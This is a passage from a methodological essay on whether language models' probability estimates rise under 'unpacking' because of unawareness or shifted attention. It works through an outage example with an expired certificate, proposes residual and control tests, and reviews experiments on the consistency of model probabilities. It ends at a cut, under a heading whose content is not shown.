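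However, an estimate can also be stable for a more mundane reason. Models tend to write only a few different percentages, so one might repeat 20% just because it often writes that number. The estimate should also change when the facts do, for instance by rising for a hobby site that runs on one old server. Wu cites Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal to combine accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for attributing beliefs to models.

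Even a stable and well-informed estimate of 20% is only evidence of a belief about outages as a whole. The attention explanation also requires that certificates already had a share in the 20%. The unawareness explanation requires only that certificates had no share in the calculation that produced the 20%, which could be true even of a system with no beliefs.

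## The behaviour each explanation predicts

A rise from 20% to 26% is not enough to tell whether the packed estimate included expired certificates. In support theory's terms, suppose "an outage" has a weight of 20 in the packed question and "no outage" a weight of 80.

If the model left certificates out of its packed estimate, all 20 units belong to other causes. Naming certificates adds a possibility with, say, 8 units. Outages then total 28 units, "no outage" stays at 80, and the estimate rises to 28/108, or 25.9%.

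If the packed estimate included certificates, they accounted for some of the 20 units, say 4, and the other causes for 16. Naming certificates raises their weight from 4 to 12, so outages again weigh 28 and the estimate is again 25.9%.

| | Packed question | Certificates named, if left out before | Certificates named, if included before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired certificate | not listed | 8 | 12 |
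| Any other cause | not listed | 20 | 16 |
| All outages | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| No outage | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Estimate for an outage | 20% | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The explanations predict different weights for "any other cause", and neither total shows that weight. Repeating the two questions would only measure the totals more precisely.

### The residual test

A researcher can find that weight by asking for three probabilities at once: an outage caused by an expired certificate, an outage from any other cause, and no outage. A model that had left certificates out would give 7.4%, 18.5% and 74.1%, while one that had included them would give 11.1%, 14.8% and 74.1%.

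The useful comparison is between "an outage from any other cause" (the residual) and "no outage". If certificates contributed nothing to the packed estimate, the ratio of the residual to "no outage" should still be 20 to 80, or 20% if we count only those two possibilities. If certificates had 4 of the 20 units, the ratio drops to 16 to 80, or 16.7%. The residual's own probability is a poor guide, because it falls from 20% to 18.5% even for the model that had left certificates out, since adding a new possibility reduces the probability of all the old ones.

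A gap of 3.3 points is easy to miss. If answers vary between conversations with a standard deviation of five points, the researcher needs about 40 answers to each wording for the gap to equal three standard errors. A model that gives only a few different percentages might not show the gap at all.

The test is one case of a definition by Ahn and Ergin. They divide the possibilities into three events, here a certificate outage, any other outage and no outage, and compare two bets. One bet pays $100 for any outage. The other pays $100 only for an outage with a different cause, so it groups certificate outages with "no outage". Neither bet lists certificate outages separately. People who have overlooked certificates will value the bets equally, since both look to them like a bet on the other outages. An event is "suppressed" if people value the two bets equally for every such three-way division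 and every choice of prizes. It is "completely unforeseen", which Ahn and Ergin describe as "null only when it is not explicitly mentioned", if it also gets some weight once a description lists it.

Ahn and Ergin called these events "completely overlooked" in the version they published in 2010. That name suits language models better, because a model can overlook certificates even if it has the concept.

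An event is suppressed if adding it to any other event leaves that event's weight unchanged. If "an expired certificate" is suppressed, "an outage" must weigh the same as "an outage from any other cause", which the residual test checks. "A hardware failure or an expired certificate" must also weigh the same as "a hardware failure", and so on for every other grouping that doesn't cover all the possibilities. A model that passes the residual test has met only one of these conditions.

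At the other extreme are events the judge has fully taken into account. Naming one of them never changes a choice, and its weight and the residual's add up to the packed weight. Many events fall between the extremes, including certificates in the attention example, where they had 4 units before the question named them and 12 afterwards. A researcher can therefore report how much of the named weight the packed estimate already contained:

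(packed weight − residual weight) / named weight

The fraction is 0 if the packed estimate left out certificates, 1/3 in the attention example, and 1 if the packed estimate counted them in full.

These comparisons are all made against "no outage", so its weight has to stay the same when the question changes. Both questions therefore still need the random-draw statement, because the model might otherwise treat the mention of certificates as evidence.

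The link between the definition and the weights also requires that a whole never weigh less than one of its parts, which isn't true for some models. In the image experiments by Noh and colleagues, 31% of merged options received at least five points less than the most probable option inside them, and an average of the members predicted a merged option's probability better than their sum did. Suppose the weight of "an outage" were the geometric mean of its parts' weights (the square root of their product). If certificates weighed 5 and the other causes 20, the outage would weigh 10, half as much as the residual. If both parts weighed 20, the outage would also weigh 20, and the model would pass the residual test even though it had given certificates as much weight as all the other causes together.

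### Passing the test for the wrong reason

A model can also pass by following the ignorance prior, which splits probability evenly among the options. It gives 50% each to "an outage" and "no outage", and a third each when there are three options, so the residual is as likely as "no outage" both times. In Ahn and Ergin's theory, a judge who answers this way is unaware. They prove that if all events are completely unforeseen, all weights must be equal. But a language model that has a great deal of information about outages might split its probability evenly because it isn't using that information, or because it treats the question as a form to fill in.

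Even a mild pull towards equal probabilities can make a cause that was counted look as if it was left out. The operator in the section on shifted attention believed that the chance of an outage was 10%, including 1% for certificates, and each of the operator's weights contained a bonus of 5. The packed event therefore weighs 15 against 95 for "no outage", and the residual, which excludes certificates, weighs 14 against 95. If these are the only two possibilities, the probability drops from 13.6% to 12.8%, which would be hard to distinguish from no drop, although the operator had counted certificates in full. The test has little power when the sub-case is a small part of the event, so a researcher should pick sub-cases to which the model gives a substantial share when asked directly.

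A different model might ignore the exclusion. If it treats "an outage from any cause other than an expired certificate" as "an outage", it will repeat its packed estimate and so seem to have left certificates out of that estimate. This is plausible because models often mishandle "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?", each in a separate request. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

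Yoon and colleagues traced the problem inside four open models, where "not" weakened the retrieval of the original answer, such as Madrid, and strengthened a favourite alternative of the same kind, such as Paris. The models did not use the original answer to work out what to exclude, so when they gave Madrid a very high probability, the weakening was often not enough. The answer to these questions was a name, and a model might handle "any other cause" better when it has to give a probability. But to subtract certificates from an estimate, the model must also use what it is supposed to exclude.

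A control can detect both kinds of false pass. The researcher asks the model many times to list causes of outages, picks a cause it lists every time, such as hardware failure, and excludes that cause instead. Suppose hardware failure has 12 of the 20 units.

| Kind of model | Packed event against "no outage" | Excluding certificates | Excluding hardware failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left certificates out | 20 to 80 | 20 to 80 | 8 to 80 |
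| Included certificates | 20 to 80 | 16 to 80 | 8 to 80 |
| Ignores exclusions | 20 to 80 | 20 to 80 | 20 to 80 |
| Splits evenly | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |

Only a model that had left certificates out keeps its ratio when the question excludes certificates and lowers it when the question excludes hardware failure. The hardware question is a control, and Yoon and colleagues' finding about confidence suggests that it is hard to pass, since hardware failure is probably the cause the model is surest of. A model that subtracts hardware failure has probably understood the certificate question too, but failing to subtract it doesn't show that the model misunderstood that question.

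The same control also works for a model that takes 20% from the overall failure rate of similar services and then gives the same figure for "any other cause", counting certificates twice. Its residual looks like that of a model that had left certificates out, but it would probably still give 20% when the question excludes hardware failure too.

Exclusions can also lower answers when they should have no effect. With first-token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs that Li and colleagues tested. A model that does this might lower its estimate for any question with a complicated condition, which would look like evidence for shifted attention. To measure this effect, the researcher can exclude something that doesn't cause outages, such as a change to the company's logo. The ratio should stay at 20 to 80. If it drops, the researcher should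 expect a drop of about the same size from excluding certificates.

### When the model leaves a cause out only sometimes

So far, the model has either always included certificates or always left them out. A model that reasons before it answers might include them in some conversations and not in others. Suppose certificates weigh 12 whenever the model includes them, the other causes weigh 16, and the model leaves certificates out of two thirds of its answers to the packed question. Those answers are 16/96, or 16.7%, and the rest are 28/108, or 25.9%. The average is just under 20%.

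When the longer question names certificates, every answer is 25.9%, so the average rises by about six points. The rise comes entirely from the answers that had left certificates out. But the residual weighs 16 against 80, as it did in the attention example, so a researcher who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the packed estimate had included certificates and underweighted them.

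The distribution of individual answers can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model gives certificates too little weight every time, its packed answers should cluster around 20%. If it sometimes leaves them out, the answers should form two groups, near 17% and near 26%, and naming certificates should remove the lower group. This test works only if the researcher samples complete answers with their reasoning, because a first-token probability taken before any reasoning is the same each time, apart from small technical variation.

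### Other patterns that could separate the explanations

Several other observations are relevant to the question and don't require the model to subtract anything. In this table, "left out" means the packed estimate gave the sub-case no weight.

| Observation | If the sub-case was left out | If it was included but underweighted | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate falls after naming | Cannot happen | Can happen | The judge may have reserved too much for unknown causes |
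| The question names a cause the model always lists | No rise | Rise | The model may list a cause but not use it in an estimate |
| Size of the rise for different causes | Follows how often the model fails to list them | Need not follow it | Causes that rarely come to mind may also get little weight |
| The packed question comes later in the same conversation | Estimate stays high | Estimate falls back | The model may repeat its earlier number |
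| The model reasons before answering | Rise disappears if the reasoning reaches the cause | Some rise can remain | Thorough reasoning may differ in other ways |
| Price of cover for all outages, compared with cover for the causes the model lists | Same price | Cover for all outages is worth more | The model may know that broad insurance costs more |
| Ratios among possibilities that the new wording doesn't touch | Unchanged | Unchanged | The mention may be evidence |

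Suppose naming certificates lowers the weight of all outages from 20 to 15, so that the estimate drops to 15/95, or 15.8%. This can't happen if the packed estimate just left certificates out, because the other causes keep their 20 units and certificates can't have a negative weight. The attention explanation allows it, since a weak example can displace stronger ones, as atypical examples seem to do in people.

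Some forms of unawareness could still produce a fall. Ahn and Ergin describe a car owner who knows little about engines and pays more for a warranty that doesn't list the parts, because the owner imagines more unknown components than there are. A model might likewise reserve 10 of its 20 units for causes it hasn't thought of. When the question names certificates, the model might then cut that reserve by more than it gives to certificates.

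**Causes the model always lists.** If a model includes hardware failure every time it lists causes of outages, unawareness predicts that naming hardware failure shouldn't raise its probability estimate. A rise would therefore favour shifted attention. However, listing causes and estimating a probability are different tasks, and the model could use information about hardware failures in one but not the other. The evidence is stronger if the model also mentions hardware failure in the reasoning that leads to its packed estimate.

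**Rises that follow omissions.** If unawareness is the explanation, then the more often the model omits a cause, the more naming it should raise the estimate. With the weights from the model that sometimes omits certificates, the rise is 9.3 points multiplied by the share of packed answers that omit them. The rise is 6.2 points if that share is two thirds, 3.1 if it is one third, and zero if the model never omits certificates.

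The attention explanation can produce a similar pattern, because a cause the model rarely lists may also get little weight when the model does take it into account. A fair comparison needs causes to which the model assigns similar probabilities when asked about each directly, but which it lists at very different rates. If naming the causes it lists less often still produces larger rises, unawareness is the better explanation. If every named cause adds roughly the same amount, including far-fetched ones, a pull towards the ignorance prior is more likely.

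**Persistence.** Ahn and Ergin argue that if the effect comes from reminding, later choices should reflect every possibility the person has read about. If it comes from salience, the effect might depend only on the current wording. A researcher could name certificates, change the subject, and then ask the packed question. An estimate that stays near 26% would favour the unawareness explanation, and a return to 20% would favour the attention explanation.

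With a language model, the first of these results is weak evidence, because the model can still read both the mention and its earlier answer. To remove the earlier answer, the researcher can mention certificates without asking for a probability. A return to 20% is somewhat more informative. It would suggest that mentioning certificates earlier in the conversation isn't enough to raise the estimate, although the model could also have overlooked them again.

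If the model reasons before answering the packed question and mentions expired certificates unprompted, the unawareness explanation predicts that the longer wording won't raise its estimate. The researcher can test this by comparing the packed answers whose reasoning mentions certificates with the answers to the longer question. If both groups average about 26%, reminding the model of certificates is enough to explain the rise. If those packed answers are still lower, the wording has some further effect, perhaps because the model discusses a cause named in the question more than one that appears seventh in its own list.

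Sorting answers this way gives weaker evidence than an experiment. Reasoning that mentions certificates may be longer, and may mention other causes that raise the estimate. The model may also bring up certificates only to dismiss them.

### Bets and precautions against unnamed causes

All the tests that name certificates share a weakness. Piermont (2017) points out in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* that nobody can be unaware of an option while answering a question about it. A test can avoid this problem by using only causes that the model has already supplied.

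Suppose the model lists hardware failures, faulty updates and a few other causes, but not certificates. In separate conversations, the researcher asks what it would pay for each of two insurance policies. One pays $1,000 for any outage next month, and the other pays $1,000 only for an outage from a listed cause. If the packed estimate of 20% came entirely from the listed causes, both policies are worth $200. If 4 of the 20 points came from certificates, the narrower policy is worth about $160.

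The policies must not appear side by side. In Ahn and Ergin's example, a new professor who has read two health plans has the medical events from both in mind when judging either. Listing the causes in the narrower policy is also a form of unpacking, so it might raise that policy's price and hide the difference.

If the model puts a higher price on the broad policy, it may have included certificates in its estimate, or it may have allowed for causes it couldn't name. Piermont proposes a way to detect people who know that they haven't thought of every possibility. In his example, Hal will need a new phone in six months and must tell his mother today which one to buy. If he is only uncertain about prices, he can leave instructions for every case ("if this one costs less than $500, buy it; otherwise buy the other"). If he suspects that there are phones he has never heard of, no set of instructions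 is sure to get him the best one. He may then pay to postpone the decision, even though he could have left any instructions he liked.

Piermont proves that someone who is fully aware is always willing to commit to some plan. People who would rather pay for a delay than commit to any plan must therefore be unaware of something and know that they are. People who are unaware of something but don't suspect it have no reason to delay, so the test can't detect their unawareness.

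An experimenter can measure how much a person values being able to decide later without mentioning anything new. The person writes a plan and names the smallest payment they would accept to commit to it, and a computer then draws a random amount. If the draw is lower than the named payment, the person can decide later. Otherwise, they receive the amount drawn and have to follow the plan. The person does best by naming their true figure, because it affects only whether they commit, not how much they are paid for committing. In the outage example, the plan could specify a repair for each kind of failure, and the payment would measure how much the model values being free to choose a repair it hasn't thought of yet.

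*A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018) also uses choices over time, to separate unforeseen events from foreseen events whose likelihood is ambiguous. That distinction matters here because uncertainty about how often disks fail might lead a model to avoid a commitment even if its list of causes is complete.

A language model's reluctance to commit doesn't show which cause it has missed, and the model may have learned from its training text that cautious operators keep their options open. The result would be more convincing if the model paid more for a delay on subjects where its lists of causes were less complete.

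### Why unchanged ratios don't help

Both explanations predict that naming certificates will leave the ratio between the probabilities of hardware failure and "no outage" unchanged, so finding an unchanged ratio wouldn't favour either one. The unawareness explanation predicts this because of reverse Bayesianism, the principle that adding a new possibility preserves the relative probabilities of the old ones.

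Suppose a list gives hardware failure a weight of 12, other outages 8, and no outage 80. Splitting certificates off from "other outages" changes the total weight, and so changes every probability. But the ratio of hardware failure to no outage stays at 12 to 80, because both weights are divided by the same total. In Ahn and Ergin's model, this is true of any two possibilities that the new description leaves whole. The ratio is the same whether certificates had no weight before the split or too little, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. The residual test avoids this problem by looking at "other outages", the possibility that the split changes.

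A change in ratios that should stay the same would count against both explanations. The mention may have acted as evidence, or the model may have no fixed weights for the possibilities. Noh and colleagues tested this in an image model with 0.85 billion parameters. Restoring the original ratios would have meant moving 6.4 points of probability between the remaining options after they dropped one, and 5.5 points after they added an irrelevant one. But reordering the options alone changed the answers by 5.5 points, so much of the change may have been ordinary instability.

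A ratio can also stay the same by coincidence. *Supplement to "Framing Contingencies"* (Ahn and Ergin, 2010) gives an abstract example, restated here with dates. A judge who splits probability evenly is asked which half of the year the next outage will fall in, and gives each half 50%. Someone then mentions the period from April to September, which divides both halves. The judge now gives each of the four quarters 25%, so the halves are still equally likely. If the original list had been "January to March", "April to June" and "the second half", the first half would have started out twice as likely as the second. Mentioning the same period would then have split only the second half and made the two equal. One unchanged ratio is therefore not enough to show that a judge already had a possibility in mind. Naming the possibility must make no difference under every more detailed description.

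### What fresh conversations make possible

A researcher can ask a language model the packed question, the certificate question and every control in separate, fresh conversations, in any order. The same parameters then produce every answer, whereas separate groups of people might have answered even the same question differently. This requires turning off any feature that carries information between conversations.

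This also lets the researcher check whether the model behaves as if each description had a fixed weight. If it does, the ratio between the probabilities of a hardware failure and an expired certificate should be the same whichever comparisons are used to find it. Suppose the model's estimates make a hardware failure three times as likely as a faulty update, and a faulty update half as likely as an expired certificate. Multiplying the ratios makes a hardware failure one and a half times as likely as an expired certificate. Comparing each of them with "no outage" should give the same figure. Ahn and Ergin mention an experiment in which people's predictions about basketball games followed this rule closely. If a model breaks it by a wide margin, weights such as 16 and 20 don't describe the model, and the residual test has little meaning.

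Even in a fresh conversation, mentioning a sub-case can affect how a model answers the rest of the same question. In another of Ahn and Ergin's examples, a doctor who lists types of surgery forgets laminotomies but remembers them when asked about spinal surgery. The words "expired security certificate" might similarly lead a model to consider expired domain names, which belong to "any other cause". If domain names add 4 units to a residual that would otherwise weigh 16, the residual weighs 20, and the model seems to have left certificates out even though it had included them. Excluding "expired certificates, domain names and licences" together would reduce this risk.

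### What behaviour cannot show

Even without these side effects, the residual test can show that certificates had no weight in the packed estimate, but not why. The same result could occur if the model never learned about a cause or if it learned about the cause but didn't use it, and Ahn and Ergin doubt that behaviour can fully distinguish the two cases.

The test also can't show whether a model had considered a cause that gets no weight even when the question names it. If a model gives a meteorite strike on the data centre a probability of practically zero, naming it doesn't change the estimate, and the residual gets the same weight as the packed event. This would happen whether the model dismissed meteorites in reaching its packed estimate or never considered them. Ahn and Ergin accept that choices can't distinguish these two cases.

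Schipper finds a related limit in the theory of unawareness. For every judge who is unaware of some possibilities, we can construct a model that includes every possibility, gives probability zero to those the judge doesn't consider, and leads to the same choices. Schipper objects that these zeros are not the judge's own beliefs, because an outside observer assigned them. But an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the judge is unaware of a possibility or gives it probability zero.

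## What experiments on language models have found

No published experiment appears to have compared a language model's answers to a packed description and to an unpacked one with a residual, or to have given a model a fault tree with missing branches. The rise from 20% to 26% is therefore still hypothetical, and the evidence has to come from similar experiments.

Most experiments on language models check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tests whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one, and whether a specific claim gets a higher probability than a general one that includes it. Such checks detect errors, like the human-like inconsistencies that Zhu and Griffiths found, but don't show what causes them. A few newer experiments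 compare descriptions closely enough to provide evidence about the two explanations.

### Naming the alternatives

Li and colleagues ran the closest experiment, which compared "the label is not C" with "the label is either A or B". In 100 of the 160 texts, the model had to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it had to judge whether passages from medical research supported the answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". Every prompt defined all three labels and stated that exactly one applied.

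The questions covered every label, so consistent answers must average one third for single labels and two thirds for the other two forms, whichever label is correct.

| Question | Consistent average | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | Qwen3.8-27B, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label C? | 33.3% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 34.2% |
| Is the label not C? | 66.7% | 67.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Is the label either A or B? | 66.7% | 62.4% | 43.5% | not asked |

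Naming the two alternatives lowered Qwen's average by 6.3 points, slightly more than Jev's five-point fall. This is good evidence, at least for these two systems, that mentioning a possibility doesn't always add weight to it, since naming A and B should then have raised the average. The broader attention explanation could still be right, because a weak example can also lower support for a description. One of the two named labels often fits the text badly, and a system that partly averages the labels instead of adding them would underrate the pair.

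The experiment can't test unawareness because the definitions showed the system all three labels every time. The system therefore saw A and B even when it was asked about "not C", whereas a question about "an outage" might not mention certificates.

The fall was much larger for the sentence pairs (7.2 points for Jev and 9.8 for Qwen) than for the medical passages (1.4 and 0.3), so it was much less general than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues used one wording for each form of question, so some of the fall may come from the particular labels or from odd phrasing, such as "Is it true that the label is either entailment or neutral?"

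The result may also depend on how the model's answer is read. Qwen's written answers to the "not C" questions were more than 20 points higher than its first-token answers. The researchers didn't collect written answers to the "either A or B" questions, so we don't know whether Qwen's written estimates would also have fallen.

The readout affects the sums. Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels summed to 0.71 on average, compared with Jev's 1.14, but Qwen's written probabilities summed to about 1.03. The 1.03 figure combines about 0.91 for the sentence pairs with about 1.22 for the medical passages. Qwen was thus superadditive or subadditive depending on the readout and the subject. Every prompt contained all the labels, so forgotten labels can't explain either result.

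### Options joined by "or"

Estimates might fall because models handle "or" badly, whatever the named cases are. The image questions of Noh and colleagues support this. Their original list gives A and B as separate options, and their merged list joins them with "or" into one. Both lists name A and B, so unawareness and shifted attention can't explain the fall through a mention that only one list contains.

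A pull towards the ignorance prior would lower the merged option's probability, but by too little to explain the result for the question about the guitar and the dog. The prior gives A and B two thirds of the probability when they are two of three options, and half when they are merged into one of two. In that question, "upper left" got 0.98 on the original list of three, so the pull (λ) could be at most 0.03, even if the probability without it was 1. A pull that weak would leave the merged option at about 0.98 too, but the model gave it 0.31.

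The shortfall averaged 11.5 points in the smallest model (0.85 billion parameters) and 5.4 points in the largest (26 billion). In the smallest model, it was almost the same whether the model had answered the original question correctly (11.0 points) or not (12.2). Further training on correct answers didn't reduce it.

Noh and colleagues reduced the bias in the smallest model by training it on regrouped versions of the questions, with target probabilities that added up across the regroupings. Before this training, making the regrouped answers match the original ones would have meant moving an average of 14.8 points of probability between options. Afterwards it was 5.8 points, and the model had also become more accurate. The bias therefore depends on how developers train a model, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

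The choice format accounts for some of the inconsistency, but probably not most of it. When the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, it fell only from 14.8 points to 11.6.

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found similar errors in probabilities that a model wrote as numbers. They gave GPT-5, a model from August 2025, a questionnaire that Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each of 553 sessions began with one participant's age, gender, education and home state. The model then gave 78 probabilities, such as the probability that Joe Biden would win Ohio and the probability that he would win Ohio or Missouri.

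GPT-5 made far fewer errors than people did:

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| "A and B" judged more likely than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Average error in the sum for the two candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average error in the sum for all four results in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |

GPT-5 appears hardly subadditive in the last two rows, but this is weak evidence that it would resist an unpacking effect, because the model could see its last seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so after giving Trump 60% in Ohio, it could subtract that from 100 to get Biden's chance. It could not do this with questions about an outage asked in separate conversations.

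GPT-5's low "or" estimates may follow arithmetically from its high "and" estimates rather than from a bias against lists. Sessions with larger "or" errors nearly always had larger "and" errors too (a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people). For any two events, P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). If a model's answers satisfy this rule and its "and" estimate is three points above its estimate of P(B), its "or" estimate must be three points below its estimate of P(A).

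These results matter for the outage question because "an expired certificate or any other cause" also contains "or". If a model underrates descriptions that contain "or", naming certificates could lead it to give them more weight without raising its overall estimate, and a rise of six points would understate the effect of naming them. A control question that contains "or" but no particular cause, such as "an outage from one cause or another", would help measure the bias.

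### Changes with no sub-case involved

Rewording a question can change an estimate substantially, even when no sub-case is named. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and it answered 3%. When they asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures", it answered 10%. This difference is nearly four times as large as a rise from 20% to 26% on the log-odds scale. The researchers chose this example to illustrate inconsistency, so the difference is probably larger than most, but it shows how much comparing a single pair of wordings can mislead.

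Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency in a way that takes every question into account. They asked 15 models, in a separate session for each question, how likely a share's return the next day was to fall in various ranges, some of which contained others. In one example, a model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges and 81.7% to the range that combined them, which was 3.3 points higher than the sum of the two.

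The measure of inconsistency is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. It equals the largest change to any single answer when we replace the model's answers with the closest consistent set. The average was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. A model with an average near 20 points could easily give probabilities six points apart for two descriptions of the same outage.

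Details in the prompt changed the result even for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became more consistent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each range. They became less consistent when the prompt named the company, and less consistent again when it added a news headline. Irrelevant details increased the inconsistency up to tenfold, though for this model that is still only about two points. The measure doesn't show whether the probabilities for wholes or for parts were too high, so it favours neither explanation. The effect of irrelevant details does suggest that an unpacking experiment should include a version with an irrelevant detail of similar length. Andrews and Sarkar used only written probabilities, so their figures may not apply to other readouts.

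The form of the requested answer can also change how much wording matters. Jhang asked models for several estimates at once, sometimes with a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points on problems that Bayes' rule can solve exactly, and widened the gap between matched framings by 3.9 points. For any given set of answers, using the weights instead of a plain average made almost no difference, so the change came from asking for them. The measured size of an unpacking effect might likewise depend on whether the researcher asks for one number or several.

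### Parts that add up to too much or too little

A model's estimates for the parts can also add up to more than its estimate for the whole because it gives typical values when it is unsure. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, demonstrated this with population figures. The US Census divides counties into tracts and tracts into block groups. The researchers asked six models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for the populations of 30 tracts near Chicago and of their 89 block groups, one area at a time.

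A tract's population is the sum of its block groups' populations, but the models' estimates for the block groups did not sum to their estimates for the tract. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the typical discrepancy was 12%, while variation between repeated answers would have produced only about 5%. The block group estimates typically summed to less than the tract estimate in tracts with two block groups, but to between 20% and 65% more in tracts with five, depending on the model and its settings. Only two tracts had five block groups, but a second study with 300 tracts confirmed that the excess grows with the number of block groups.

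Guessing a typical size for each kind of area produces this pattern. Suppose a model estimates 3,000 people for every tract and 1,000 for every block group. The block groups in a tract then add up to less than the tract's estimate if there are two of them, and more if there are five. Shah and colleagues got the same pattern from simple statistical formulas that estimated each area's population from its land area and location. A formula can't forget a block group or pay more attention to one, so the parts can exceed the whole without either process.

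The larger study also included 60 tracts that consist of a single block group, so both names refer to the same area. Models gave estimates 17% to 29% lower when the question called the area a block group. The name suggested a smaller place, much as mentioning a certificate might suggest a badly run service, without adding anything the models had left out.

The same could happen with probabilities. If a model gives every rare cause of an outage a typical small probability, the sum will grow with the number of causes, whether or not its estimate for all outages left anything out. A sum like Jev's 1.14 is therefore poor evidence for either explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol's discrepancy on the populations didn't shrink with more reasoning. It was 12.0% at low effort, 12.6% at medium and 13.4% at high. All of these answers were written numbers, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the estimates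 were read out another way.

### Rebuilding an estimate from its cases

Potash avoided some of the problems with sums by weighting the estimate for each case by that case's probability. The outage example used the same calculation to get 20% from the risks with and without a lapsing certificate. If a model is consistent, its direct estimate should match the one calculated this way.

Potash measured the difference as the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the rebuilt one. An unpacking effect would make this difference negative, because asking about the cases separately would bring in something the direct answer had missed or underweighted, which would raise the rebuilt estimate. For example, a direct answer of 20% and a rebuilt one of 26% would give a difference of −0.34.

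| Model | Average size of the difference | Average with its sign | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The signed averages are small, and some are positive while others are negative. If rebuilding an estimate from named cases reliably raised it, most of these averages would be clearly negative. This counts against a general tendency of that kind in current models, whether the proposed cause is unawareness or shifted attention. Most of the inconsistency varied from question to question, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove it.

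One set of questions resembles the outage problem. Each described a pump with exactly one of three faults (a worn bearing, a cracked impeller or a clogged intake) and asked how likely the pump was to fail within 30 days. When the prompt gave the evidence in words such as "usually", most models gave similar answers whether they considered the faults together or one at a time. The two answers differed by an average of 0.04 to 0.11 for every model except GLM, for which the average was 0.28. This is modest evidence against a strong attention effect when the prompt lists every cause, though it comes from only 20 questions.

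Gemini's results came closest to an unpacking effect. On questions about a claim made up of several linked statements, with verbal descriptions of how reliable the sources were, its direct answers were on average 0.32 lower than its rebuilt ones, nearly as large a difference as in the outage example. Across all question types, Gemini's two estimates differed by more than 0.5 in 25 cases, and the rebuilt estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of them. That would fit a model whose direct answers leave something out. But for Claude Haiku 5.5 the rebuilt estimate was closer in only 28% of such cases, and over all questions it was closer less than half the time for every model.

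For Gemini, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The prompt contained the records for every case, so the model didn't have to think of any possibility itself, though it might still have failed to use one. The separate questions also included an instruction to suppose that a reliable check had confirmed a particular case, which is stronger than naming an expired certificate as one possible cause.

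Longer reasoning didn't make the estimates more consistent. The two most consistent models reasoned least, and when Potash compared three phrasings of the same question, the one that led to more reasoning didn't produce more consistent estimates. If short searches caused the inconsistency, longer ones should have reduced it. This is only weak evidence against a search account of the outage question, because a model that already has all the records has little to search for. Potash used only the probabilities that the models wrote in their answers.

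### Information that does not reach the total

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models leave out information they have. The researchers repeatedly split a population into two groups, as one might divide adults by age and then by region. They described each small group to a model and asked for an estimate. Then they averaged the estimates, weighted by group size, and compared the result with the model's direct estimate for the whole population.

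The direct and rebuilt estimates often disagreed. In experiments that asked models to answer as members of the groups, the rebuilt estimates often matched data from real people better than the direct ones. Wolf and colleagues call this the "macro fallacy". It persisted when they divided the population differently or changed the estimation task. They conclude that models have relevant information about the groups but don't reliably use it when estimating the total.

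This supports the unawareness explanation in its broad sense, because a direct estimate seems to leave out information that the model can use when a prompt names the group. GPT-4o showed a similar gap in the number game. The attention explanation fits the result less well, because if naming a group only distorted the weight it received, we would have no particular reason to expect the rebuilt estimates to be more accurate.

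Rebuilding an estimate from its parts can improve accuracy even if the direct estimate left nothing out, because errors in the separate estimates can partly cancel out. The rebuilt estimate should therefore be compared with an average of equally many direct estimates. Shah and colleagues also found that averaging a model's tract estimate with the sum of its block-group estimates made the tract estimate more accurate in every setting, but a pull towards typical sizes could explain why the two disagreed.

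The task also differs from the outage question because Wolf and colleagues described every group and weighted each by its size, whereas the outage question names one cause and leaves the rest in a residual. Their result makes it plausible that a model could know about expired certificates without using that information in a packed estimate. It doesn't show that mentioning certificates alone would make the estimate more accurate, since the model might give them too much weight once the question names them. The answers also came from prompts that described the groups in words, and a different readout might change how much information the direct estimate reflects.

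## Whether the model can supply the sub-case itself

The evidence so far has come mainly from the estimates themselves, but a researcher can also check whether a model brings up expired certificates when nobody has mentioned them. If it never does, it probably didn't consider them in its packed estimate, but if it always does, supporters of the unawareness explanation have to explain why the estimate left them out.

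### Asking for a list

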